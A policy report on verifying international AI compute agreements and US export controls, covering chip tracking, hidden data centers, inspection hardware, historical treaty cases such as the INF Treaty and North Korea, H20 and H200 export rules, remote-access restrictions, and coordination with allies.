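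Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the inspectors' job into three tasks: checking that monitored chips are used within the rules, bringing every new chip under monitoring, and finding any chips that a state has hidden. The first task gets the most attention in existing proposals, but Koopmanschap and Barten think the search for hidden chips would fail first.

| Check | Available today? | Secrets it could expose |
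|---|---|---|
| Production and sales records | Companies keep them, but no international body audits them | Customers, prices and output |
| Location of chips | Yes, by visiting them; remote checks need more secure chips | Where a country keeps its computing power |
| Satellite images and power use | Yes, for large sites | Little, since countries already photograph each other |
| On-site inspection | Yes, if the host agrees | The number of chips, the layout and the security |
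| Devices that record computation | Mostly designs and early prototypes | Models, code and customers' data |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Yes | Anything employees know |
| Intelligence gathering | Yes | A government's own sources, if it has to prove its case |

### From the factory to the data center

New chips are the easiest to track because so few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC produces almost all of the most advanced chips, three firms supply the high-bandwidth memory they need, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes the machines that print their finest circuits. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory and check that it arrives at a declared data center. Koopmanschap and Barten don't think anyone could build a secret factory for frontier AI chips today. If tracking failed, governments could still halt production at the few factories that make these chips.

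Existing chips are harder to track. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but matched only 15 percent to specific buildings. Epoch looked for large sites and relied on public sources, so a treaty body that could demand private records would do better.

Sellers' records can't fully account for smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 chips into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total computing power. Investigators can find some of this trade. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that studies illicit networks, used Chinese government records to identify at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips that Chinese universities and research institutions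 had bought in about half a year, but these are a tiny share of the trade.

Chips could also report their own location by answering signals from servers in known places. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply that arrives within 4 milliseconds of the server's signal must come from no more than 600 kilometers away. Inspectors would learn only a chip's rough location and wouldn't need to visit. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) identifies the main weakness as the secret key that each chip uses to identify itself. Anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

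### Searching for hidden sites

Analysts can recognize a large data center in satellite images by its cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable detection at about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. That limit is far too high for a strict treaty like the MIRI draft, which would require monitoring of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. Running at 40 percent of full speed, 10,000 H100s could reach the draft's limit for training a new model, 10^24 operations, in about three days.

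Better algorithms would make hidden sites harder to find. If the compute needed for a given model falls by two-thirds each year, a project that needs 100,000 chips today would need only about 10,000 in two years. Electricity records might reveal some smaller sites, but many factories and ordinary data centers use as much power, so inspectors would have many legitimate sites to check. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines the risk of underwater sites, including whether heat, sound or cameras would reveal them.

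Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer tracking chips to searching for buildings. They add that developers are getting better at training one model across many data centers, so a state may not need a large site.

### Inside a declared data center

Inspectors could start visiting data centers immediately, according to Scher and Thiergart. They would count the chips and install cameras to make sure none left. Surprise visits are more reliable. In testimony to the House science committee, Allen cited a report that smugglers had deceived inspectors who had announced their visits in advance. But governments dislike surprise visits because inspectors might see secrets that have nothing to do with the treaty.

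Counting chips doesn't show what they compute. An inspector can start by calculating how much work they could have done:

operations = number of chips × peak speed × share of peak speed achieved × seconds in use

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes this calculation for cloud companies that serve restricted customers. The companies would have to share their records, because a customer could split a large job among several of them. Under a treaty, a data center's operator would have to show that permitted work made up nearly all of the total, leaving too little for a forbidden training run.

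Inspectors need special equipment to check the operator's account. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes three kinds. The first is security features inside the chips, which could log everything the chips do. These would give inspectors the clearest view, but each country would have to trust that the manufacturer had not built in a back door. Nvidia's H100 already has some of the necessary features, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) judges that such features need more research before regulators or treaty inspectors could depend on them.

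Network taps, the second kind, copy the data that chips exchange. Operators could add some versions to existing data centers. Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that taps on a data center's external connections would cost less than 0.01 percent of the data center's cost. Taps inside the building would cost about 0.2 to 1.5 percent, because far more data flows there. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) gives a schematic design for a gateway that would collect such data.

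Much of this data would be secret, so inspectors would see only a small sample. In *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, the operator keeps the records but commits to them in advance so that it can't change them later. Inspectors then pick some records at random and check them on computers with no outside connection. If 1 percent of the records were false, a random sample of 300 would include at least one false record 95 percent of the time.

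The third kind is sensors that measure physical signals such as power use. An inspector who knows only that the declared work should take between 80 and 100 units of electricity can't object to a reading of 100. An operator who needs only 80 units for that work could therefore use the other 20 for secret work.

*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) measured how large this gap could be on Nvidia's A100 chips. In the worst case, a perfect power meter could not rule out secret work equal to 116 percent of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100 percent because some kinds of calculation run faster than others. If inspectors could also rerun the declared work under the strictest conditions, the gap would fall to about 6 percent, which is still equivalent to 6,000 chips in a data center with 100,000.

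Checking that chips are off is much easier than checking compliance with a limit on what running chips may do. Koopmanschap and Barten would cut the power wherever inspectors could not get enough assurance by other means. In a complete shutdown, however, people would lose the AI services they already use.

Experts differ on how soon the equipment could be ready. Scher and Thiergart expect most of the methods they review to need years of research, though one device for existing chips might take less than two. *Introducing Plan A* (2026) says the plan's monitoring technology would take one to two years. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that governments could verify many agreements without speculative advances, and some with existing hardware. A working device within two years seems plausible, but Baker and colleagues warn that states could probably get around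 the technical methods until researchers solve several hard problems. A device that works in a laboratory may still fail when a hostile government tries to defeat it. IFP recommends building a fully verifiable data center, which would be a good place to look for such weaknesses.

Cost is not a serious obstacle. Rodriguez and Cox put Plan A's initial equipment at less than $10 billion, plus perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent of the cost of each new data center.

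### Insiders and spies

Anyone working on a secret project might expose it. Suppose each participant has an independent 0.5 percent chance of doing so in a given year (an invented figure). The chance that at least one of them does so that year is about 63 percent for a project of 200 people and 10 percent for a project of 20. The real chance per person could be far lower in a dictatorship. Despite its size, the Soviet germ weapons program kept most of its secrets until 1989.

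Whistleblower programs and interviews need no new technology and can reveal any kind of violation. Baker and colleagues caution that the effectiveness of these methods depends on how many accomplices a violator has, how loyal they are and how well they lie. Better lie detectors might help, but governments could also use them against dissidents. To protect trade secrets, Baker and colleagues want whistleblowers to report privately and only on matters the treaty covers.

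Intelligence agencies can recruit informants, intercept messages and hack computers without the other country's permission. Their evidence is harder to use, because a government may expose its sources if it publishes the evidence and may not be believed if it doesn't. American agencies would still benefit from developing their own ways of monitoring compute, as IFP advises, since these would work even without a treaty.

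### How much a state could hide

Plan A provides some of the most detailed estimates of covert computing. Its supplement on covert projects considers a Chinese effort to divert chips that begins a year before the deal. It estimates, with 80 percent confidence, that China could hide between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The median estimate is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, or 0.75 percent of the 200 million that the scenario assumes will exist in early 2029.

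Epoch's smuggling figures suggest this range is reasonable. The chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 would make up 0.15 to 0.8 percent of 200 million H100-equivalents. If smuggling keeps growing with the industry, though, China could hide more than the supplement's estimate.

A small share could still support a large project. Epoch's median estimate is that all of China had about two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so a hidden stock of 1.5 million would equal three-quarters of that.

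According to *Introducing Plan A*, a secret project with 1.5 percent of the world's compute would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. This estimate depends on how fast the project's algorithms improve. A project with 0.75 percent of the world's compute would need algorithms about 130 times as efficient to match what all the world's chips could do at the start. That would take four and a half years if efficiency tripled every year, and a decade if it grew by about 60 percent a year. Plan A would therefore restrict progress in algorithms, but a covert team could ignore the restrictions. The team might also need less than a 130-fold improvement, because no single developer uses all the world's chips.

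The supplement's range covers what China could hide at the start, but not the chance that someone would discover the project later. According to the plan, a project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents would very likely be discovered, and discovery would be even more likely if lie detectors and monitoring improve by 2040. This is a judgment, since nobody has tried to find such a project.

### Combining checks

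Suppose three methods each have a 30 percent chance of finding a violation in a given year. If they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7³, or 66 percent. After five years it is above 99 percent.

In practice, detection methods are not independent, because a state that defeats one has often defeated others. If it leaves a building off its declaration, inspectors won't visit it or install meters there. Suppose half of secret projects are careful and half are careless, and each method has a 5 percent chance per year of finding a careful project and a 55 percent chance of finding a careless one. The average is still 30 percent.

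| Project | Chance of discovery in one year | In five years |
|---|---|---|
| Any project, if the methods are independent | 66% | 99.5% |
| Careless project | 91% | Nearly 100% |
| Careful project | 14% | 54% |
| Average of careless and careful projects | 53% | 77% |

The figures for a careful project matter most, since a government that expects inspections will try to run one.

Baker and colleagues point out that a cheating state will also choose whichever kind of violation is hardest to detect. Even excellent meters in declared data centers can't detect forbidden work done elsewhere. They propose six layers of verification, three that use technology and three that rely on people, each meant to cover every kind of large-scale violation once complete. The best combinations use methods that fail for different reasons. For example, factory records might expose a false chip count that a loyal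 workforce wouldn't report.

### Old chips and small experiments

Chips made before an agreement are hard to find because nobody tracked them from the factory, and their owners may have scattered them among ordinary buildings. This problem should shrink with time because chips wear out, and a state would struggle to replace its hidden ones if inspectors tracked all new production.

Small-scale research on algorithms is even harder to detect. Baker and colleagues limit their methods to projects that use thousands of chips for months, because checking smaller ones would require more precise measurements and more intrusion into ordinary computers, including consumers' own. But a researcher can test some ideas on a handful of chips and work out others on paper. A few loyal people may never expose each other, and their discoveries could make a harmless stock of hidden chips dangerous. Governments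 could keep track of the best researchers, as the MIRI draft suggests, but they would have to watch many people who were doing nothing wrong.

### Missile inspections under the INF Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them. Inspectors counted the missiles, watched their destruction and could make short-notice visits for 13 years. American inspectors also kept a permanent watch on a missile factory at Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The Votkinsk factory was still allowed to make a long-range missile that partly resembled a banned one, so the Americans installed an X-ray machine to examine shipments.

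The INF Treaty shows that bitter rivals can accept intrusive inspections and find ways to distinguish legal items from banned ones. But inspectors could visit only agreed sites. Washington first proposed a right to search almost anywhere, then backed away, partly because Soviet inspectors would have had the same right in the United States. AI laboratories would also object to giving foreign inspectors such broad access.

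The inspections ended in 2001. In 2014 the United States, relying on its own intelligence, accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it, and five years of American complaints did not change its behavior. The United States left the treaty in 2019. It had detected the violation, but its main remedy was to free itself from the same limits.

### North Korea's exit

North Korea joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but did not accept full inspections until 1992. Samples then suggested that it had separated more plutonium than it had declared. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) asked to inspect two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced that it would leave the treaty.

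North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in June 1993, and in 1994 it agreed to freeze its plutonium program in exchange for fuel oil and the promise of two reactors. The deal collapsed in 2002 after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December, announced its exit from the treaty in January 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006. The UN Security Council imposed sanctions only after the test.

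Verification largely worked in North Korea's case. Inspectors noticed the false declaration early, and the freeze held back plutonium production for about eight years. But enforcement failed. As Baker and colleagues note, the IAEA looks for violations and leaves the response to states, which could not agree on a strong enough one. North Korea also kept the knowledge and equipment it had acquired as a member. An AI treaty would need to settle in advance what happens to the chips and models of a country that leaves, because a breakout might take weeks instead of years.

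### Responses to a violation

Sanctions are the mildest of the main options and probably the least effective. They failed to disarm North Korea, which is poor and isolated. China is the world's largest exporter, so sanctions on it would also hurt the countries that imposed them. Both China and the United States can veto Security Council measures.

Cutting off a violator's supply of chips is more precise. It would be very effective against most countries because they can't make advanced chips. It would be less effective against China, which can make some, and the United States, which designs most of the best ones. The violator would also keep the chips it already has, so a cutoff would be too slow to stop a project that was close to success.

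The other country could instead resume its own development. This requires no allies, and the threat is credible because a government that discovers cheating will want to catch up. But it would restart the race the treaty was meant to prevent, with the violator in the lead.

Destroying compute could stop a violator directly. As part of Plan A, the AI Futures Project recommends mutually assured compute destruction, in which each country would place its newest computers where the other could reach them. Plan A also calls for destroying data centers built after the deal if it breaks down, because a long agreement would give countries time to build many more of them. In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox published, Daniel Kokotajlo said that if the deal collapsed after years of such building, the race would resume with perhaps 10 or even 100 times as much compute.

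This threat would remove much of the reason to build up legal compute and then break the agreement, but it would do less to deter a state with hidden chips. A hidden stock of 1.5 million H100-equivalents would be small if 200 million from before the deal survived, but it might be most of what was left if the two countries went on to destroy all the compute they could find. The threat also carries the same risks of false alarms and war as other forms of sabotage. If inspectors had the power to switch off a single suspect data center, both governments would have a less drastic first step.

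## Export controls on chips and models

Unlike a treaty, export controls don't require China's consent. The US government decides what American companies may sell and also claims authority over foreign products made with American technology. These controls can hurt China because the supply of AI chips depends on a few companies that Chinese firms can't yet replace.

### Where the supply chain narrows

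Nvidia dominates the design of AI chips, partly because most AI developers write code for its software, CUDA, which makes a rival chip of equal speed harder to use. Factories print chip designs onto silicon wafers with lithography machines, which project patterns of light. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and ASML, the only maker of lithography machines that use it, has never delivered one to China.

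SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, uses older machines and prints the finest layers in several passes. Every extra pass takes time and can ruin the chip, which lowers the yield, or the share of chips that work:

working chips = wafers × chips per wafer × yield

Suppose a factory processes 10,000 wafers a month, each with 60 large AI chips (invented numbers). It gets 420,000 working chips at a 70 percent yield, but only 180,000 at 30 percent.

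The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside it and feed it data. A fast processor with slow memory is idle much of the time. Two of the three companies that supply high-bandwidth memory are South Korean, and the third is American.

Controls on chips work within months, because a laboratory needs new chips for its next model. Controls on chipmaking equipment take years, because existing factories keep running and a new one can take two or three years to build and longer to perfect. Equipment sales are also harder to undo. If a set of machines can make 100,000 AI chips a year for ten years, selling China the machines gives it ten times as many chips as selling it 100,000 chips today. Chip controls therefore matter most if superintelligence is three years away, and equipment controls matter most if it is 15 years away.

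### From the 2022 rules to the H200

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the export rules for chips and models. Its *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) explains the restrictions it introduced in October 2022. Companies needed a license to sell China advanced AI chips, or equipment for factories making advanced processors and memory. Americans also needed a license to help such factories develop or produce chips.

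Nvidia responded with slower chips that stayed within the limits, including the H800, on which DeepSeek trained V3. BIS tightened the limits a year later with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), and Nvidia designed the much weaker H20. In December 2024, BIS extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory with *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). By then BIS was openly trying to limit China's ability to make its own advanced chips, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Sweeping Additional Restrictions On Semiconductors And Advanced Computing*.

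In its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licenses for advanced chips worldwide and sorted countries into three tiers. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) argued that the rule would have stifled innovation and offended dozens of countries by putting them in the second tier.

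Policy on the H20 was less steady. In April 2025 the government began requiring licenses for it, citing the risk that China would use it in a supercomputer, and Nvidia expected a charge of up to $5.5 billion, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia, AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China* (2025). Three months later the government said it would grant the licenses. Beijing then told Chinese companies to stop buying the chip, which left 700,000 H20s without customers, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia's H20 AI chips for China stuck in limbo after Beijing ban*.

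In December 2025 Trump agreed to sales of the H200, a far stronger chip. The rule that followed in January, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips below two limits. One is on memory bandwidth and the other on total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits in each number processed

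The H200 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | License policy for China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,400 | 4,000 | Case by case |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 | Case by case |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 6,000 | Case by case |
| *Limit in the January 2026 rule* | *21,000* | *6,500* | |
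| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | Presumption of denial |

Exporters also have to show that sales to China won't delay American orders. An independent American laboratory has to test a sample of each shipment, and the buyer has to screen anyone who will use the chips remotely. In total, a seller can ship China at most half as many of any one chip as it has shipped to American customers. That cap is generous for a popular chip. If Nvidia had shipped two million H200s to American customers (an invented figure), it could ship a million to China.

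The government also takes 25 percent, which it collects as a tariff when the chips enter the United States on their way to China, perhaps because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. Beijing reportedly worries that the chips could acquire hidden vulnerabilities while in the United States, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* (2026).

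### The limits on renting

Chinese companies could also rent chips they weren't allowed to buy. The 2023 rules covered exports to other countries "for an entity" based in China, but as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains, they didn't expressly cover a data center that kept the chips and sold computing time. A guest in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* said that Malaysia added about three gigawatts of data center capacity in a few years, roughly what Meta had worldwide in early 2024, and that much of it served ByteDance and other Chinese companies. Other firms bought chips through subsidiaries outside China. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China* cites a claim that they obtained hundreds of thousands of chips before BIS issued guidance in 2026 that such sales need a license.

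On November 16, 2026, BIS released a rule restricting remote access to advanced chips, and it took effect three days later. Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to a data center if they know it will give companies based in China, or another country under a US arms embargo, more than 12 million TPP of computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that data centers already providing more than that have 90 days, until mid-February, to get a license.

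Twelve million TPP is about 760 H200s. Running at 40 percent of full speed, they would need about four months to train DeepSeek's V3, a model from 2024. The limit allows ordinary business use but not a frontier training run, unless a company can combine many small rentals. To address this, BIS counts "linked data centers" together. It also requires a license when someone else uses the rented chips to train or supply models for Chinese companies, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

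The rule separately requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. American companies are exempt from this part if they report their shipments monthly. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the United Arab Emirates faces a similar requirement.

Courts may have to decide whether BIS has the power to restrict remote access to chips. BIS used to advise that selling computing capacity did not fall under the export rules, because the customer receives no goods, software or technology. It supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would have given it clearer authority, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The House passed that bill by 369 to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*, but it has not become law.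 BIS now claims that its 2023 rules already banned these rentals, so a company facing penalties for past deals could argue that it had followed BIS's advice. The new rule rests on the power to license exports, so it appears not to cover chips that never leave the United States.

There is an exception for systems that only recommend products or content, such as the one that chooses TikTok videos. But the same chips can train a language model, so BIS will need a way to check what customers run on them.

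### What the controls have achieved

Beijing has limited licensed sales at least as much as Washington has. The United States approved about ten Chinese firms to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, but no chips had arrived by mid-May, according to Khaleej Times' *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026). By November, about 600,000 were in Hong Kong pending Chinese approval to enter the mainland, and several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*.

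Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China for the quarter ending October 25. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) notes that this figure covers all Hopper chips, not only the H200. On November 17, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping Hopper chips to China but did not explain why.

Smugglers have probably supplied more chips than approved sales have. Epoch AI's middle estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025, several times what approved buyers are known to have received since. Prosecutors have caught only a small part of this trade. In December 2025 the Justice Department said it had broken up a network that exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, that is about 5,000 chips, or less than 1 percent of Epoch's estimate.

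Still, Chinese companies can't get all the chips they want. CNA reports that by the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, roughly three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent also ordered more than three million of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that the rules allow, at a total list price of over $35 billion. They would have little reason to do this if they could easily get better chips.

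Chinese developers describe the same shortage. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was a bigger problem for his company than money. In January 2026 Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen team, said that serving customers used up most of its computing power, while OpenAI could devote far more to research. Executives have reasons to blame shortages for their companies' shortcomings, but the prices support their claims.

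Chinese factories have not filled the gap. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Huawei's sales overstated what SMIC could produce, because Huawei also had a stock of processors that TSMC had made for another Chinese company before their diversion to Huawei came to light. In December 2025 Chris McGuire of CFR estimated that all the AI chips Huawei made that year would provide about 5 percent as much computing power as Nvidia's, falling to 2 percent in 2027. That forecast is a year old, and McGuire favors strict controls. But CNA reported in November 2026 that Chinese chips still could not match the H200, which Nvidia had announced three years earlier.

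Equipment controls probably explain much of the weakness of China's chip industry, although nobody can observe how it would have developed without them. Chip controls have kept China short of computing power, but smuggling and rental have greatly weakened the chip controls.

### Selling older chips or none

The Trump administration has never settled whether it should sell China older chips or no advanced chips at all. In July 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended selling the H20, which he called Nvidia's fourth-best chip, by saying he wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, stressed soon afterward that licensing the H20 did not make it a "free-for-all sale", according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Still Planning to Deny China Highest-End Chip Tech* (2025). In December 2025, Trump approved sales of the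 H200 to China, which press reports described as Nvidia's second-best chip.

According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, officials apparently made that decision because they had concluded that selling the H200 while withholding newer chips could slow China's drive for independence without giving up the American lead. Kessler defended the sales in January, but by November opponents of the sales had gained influence. When BIS announced the remote-access rule, it credited the Treasury and the National Security Council with ordering and writing it, which WilmerHale reads as a sign that the agencies disagreed about issuing it.

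The argument for selling depends on whether imports replace Chinese chips or add to them. Suppose, for illustration, that Chinese companies want two million AI chips and Huawei can make 500,000. If the United States sells them a million, Huawei still sells everything it makes, and China has three times as many chips as before. Imports would hurt Huawei only if it could make more chips than it could sell. With Chinese supply this short, H200 sales would mostly have added to China's computing power. This could change in a few years if SMIC expands.

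Advocates of selling can reply that Huawei's long-term problem is software. If Chinese developers must use Huawei's chips, they will fix the faults in its programming tools, making the chips easier for later buyers to use. This is a real drawback of the controls. But Beijing can also see the advantage of having developers use Huawei's chips, which limits what Washington can gain by selling. In July it reportedly planned to approve fewer than 200,000 H200s, for training models, while pressing companies to run models on Chinese chips. That policy would give China American chips for training, where it needed them most, while still building up Huawei.

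Beijing would probably have sought independence from American chips even without export controls. It set up a large state fund for the chip industry in 2014, long before the 2022 controls, and it discouraged purchases of the H20 and H200 after Washington had allowed them. But the controls have made the effort more urgent, because no Chinese company can count on an American supplier that may lose its export licenses in three months.

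The chip industry's main complaint is lost revenue. Its trade association reports that China bought 35 percent of the chips American companies sold in 2022 and was the largest market for chipmaking equipment (SIA, 2024). The association warns that losing those sales leaves less money for research. Nvidia had about 95 percent of China's market for advanced chips before the controls tightened. Its former chief executive, Jensen Huang, estimated that the market would be worth $50 billion in 2026.

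These losses matter less while Nvidia can sell everything it makes. An investment bank forecast that the remote-access rule would cut Nvidia's data center revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, but Nvidia's interim chief executive said other customers would take the chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). American equipment makers have a better case that losing Chinese sales hurts them, because few other countries are building factories as quickly as China. But their products would also do the most to help China become self-sufficient.

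China's commerce ministry promised "countermeasures" after the November rule but did not specify them. The threat is serious because China refines most of the world's rare earths, which American manufacturers need. Every new control therefore harms relations with China as well as commerce.

### Chips that report where they are

Location checks based on how quickly a chip responds to a server's signal could make smuggling harder. They are accurate only to within several hundred kilometers. That is enough to show that a chip sold to Malaysia has gone to China, since the two countries are well over 1,000 kilometers apart, but not to distinguish Hong Kong from neighboring Shenzhen. The checks also don't prevent remote rental, because a rented chip stays where the seller said it would be.

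The Chip Security Act, which members of both chambers introduced in May 2025, would require companies to equip advanced chips with location verification before exporting them. Exporters would also have to tell BIS if they learned of diversion or tampering. The bill, like the Remote Access Security Act, will lapse in early January unless the outgoing Congress passes it. Nvidia has developed location software, but installing it is optional, so smugglers can avoid it.

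Beijing dislikes the idea of location checks on chips. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20 chip and cited American proposals for location tracking. A narrow check that outsiders could examine might calm some of these fears, and it would be useful practice for a treaty. But if Chinese buyers don't trust chips with location checks, the requirement will also reduce the legal sales that some officials want.

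### Distillation and stolen weights

A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and anyone who has them can run the model. In January 2025, BIS put the weights of some closed models under export control for the first time (BIS, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion*, 2025). The control applied only to models trained with at least 10^26 operations, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* (2025). It was part of the AI Diffusion Rule, so it ended when BIS formally repealed that rule in November 2026.

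Its repeal makes little difference to thieves, because they ignore license requirements. But the United States lost a way to make companies protect the weights they legally store abroad.

The United States can prosecute people who steal AI technology. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and data centers. He had begun copying the files in 2022. A conviction years later may deter other employees, but it can't make the stolen information secret again, and American courts can't try a hacker who stays in China.

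The law against distillation is weaker still. A distiller usually takes only the answers that the company's servers send it, not any files. American law generally doesn't give copyright to text that a machine wrote by itself, and OpenAI's terms give the customer any rights that exist in the answers. The terms do forbid customers from using the answers to build competing models, so distillation is a breach of contract, but the contract is difficult to enforce against a company in China that uses false accounts. Using false identities or breaking through technical barriers might also violate laws against fraud and hacking.

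Sanctions would be easier to apply than a court judgment. BIS could put a distiller on its Entity List, which would stop most companies from selling it American technology without a license. This would hurt Alibaba, which has a global business, more than a startup that already gets its chips from smugglers. A broad ban on distillation could also harm American researchers, who use the technique every day, so any law should use deception and lack of consent as the criteria for what it prohibits.

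Open-weight releases make all of these measures less effective. Once a Chinese laboratory publishes a model that it distilled from Claude, anyone can copy it, and punishing the laboratory won't remove the copies. Chinese developers can also download American open-weight models and learn from them without deceiving anyone. BIS sensibly left open weights out of the 2025 control, because a license can't restrict weights that anyone can already download.

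The spread of open models also makes guarding older closed models less useful. If open models match closed ones after about six months, year-old stolen weights are worth little. Security matters most for the newest models and for those a company has not released.

### How much time controls buy

The formula for converting compute into months gives a rough idea of how much the controls affect the American lead. The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong would increase Epoch's estimate of China's computing power at the end of 2025 by about 30 percent. That would shorten the lead by a little over one month if effective compute grows 13-fold a year, and by two months if it grows fivefold. Smuggled chips made up about a third of the Chinese total, so stopping all smuggling would have added two to three months to the lead.

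Each measure gains only a modest amount of time, but the gains add up, and each month could become more valuable if AI systems take over AI research. The number of chips would then determine how many automated researchers a country can run, and a shortage that now delays a Chinese model by two months might also slow every later generation.

The advantage will shrink if China learns to make enough good chips. If China's output started at 5 percent of Nvidia's, as McGuire estimates, and doubled each year relative to Nvidia's, it would catch up in a little over four years. McGuire expects the ratio to fall instead, but his forecast covers only the next few years. A government that relies on chip controls therefore needs a plan for using the lead while it lasts, such as making models safer, securing its laboratories or negotiating limits from a position of strength.

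## Coordination with allies

American companies design most of the best AI chips, but companies in allied countries produce the chips and much of the equipment used to make them. If allied governments allow sales that Washington forbids, American companies lose business and China still gets the technology. The Republic of Agora (2025) names the Netherlands, Germany, South Korea, Japan and Taiwan as countries that control key chokepoints.

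| Item | Main suppliers | Governments that could stop the sales |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines | ASML | Netherlands |
| Immersion lithography machines, the best of the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) kind | ASML, Nikon | Netherlands, Japan |
| Other chipmaking tools | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA, Tokyo Electron | United States, Japan |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |
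| Finished advanced processors | Mostly TSMC | Taiwan |

To make its own AI chips, China needs lithography, other tools and memory, so a complete cutoff of any one of them would hold it back. But every government with a supplier would have to maintain the cutoff. If each had an independent 90 percent chance of doing so for ten years (an invented figure), an agreement between two governments would have an 81 percent chance of lasting, and one among 17 would have a 17 percent chance. Lithography is the obvious place to concentrate because a cutoff would depend on only two governments. Chinese lithography machines meet about 1 percent of China's needs, according to *New Momentum, Old Problems*, from the Washington think tank CSIS.

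So far, allies matter less as hosts of AI computing. According to Segal's figures, countries other than the United States and China had only about 10 percent of the world's AI cluster performance in May 2025.

### The Dutch and Japanese equipment rules

In 2019 ASML was about to ship its first extreme ultraviolet machine to China. Washington couldn't block the sale, because the machine contained too little American technology to fall under the US export rules then in force. According to *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an article in the partisan newsletter Amuse on X, American officials showed the Dutch an intelligence assessment instead. The Dutch let the export license lapse, and ASML never shipped the machine.

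Chinese companies turned to DUV machines. The Netherlands began requiring licenses for the better ones in September 2023 and extended the requirement a year later, citing security (Government of the Netherlands, *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment*, 2024). The extension returned licensing of two older ASML models from the US government to the Dutch government. In April 2025 the Dutch added some measuring and inspection tools, following an American update (van Gerven, *Metrology equipment to be added to Dutch export restriction list*, 2025). Japan has required licenses for 23 types of chipmaking equipment since July 2023, without naming China as the target.

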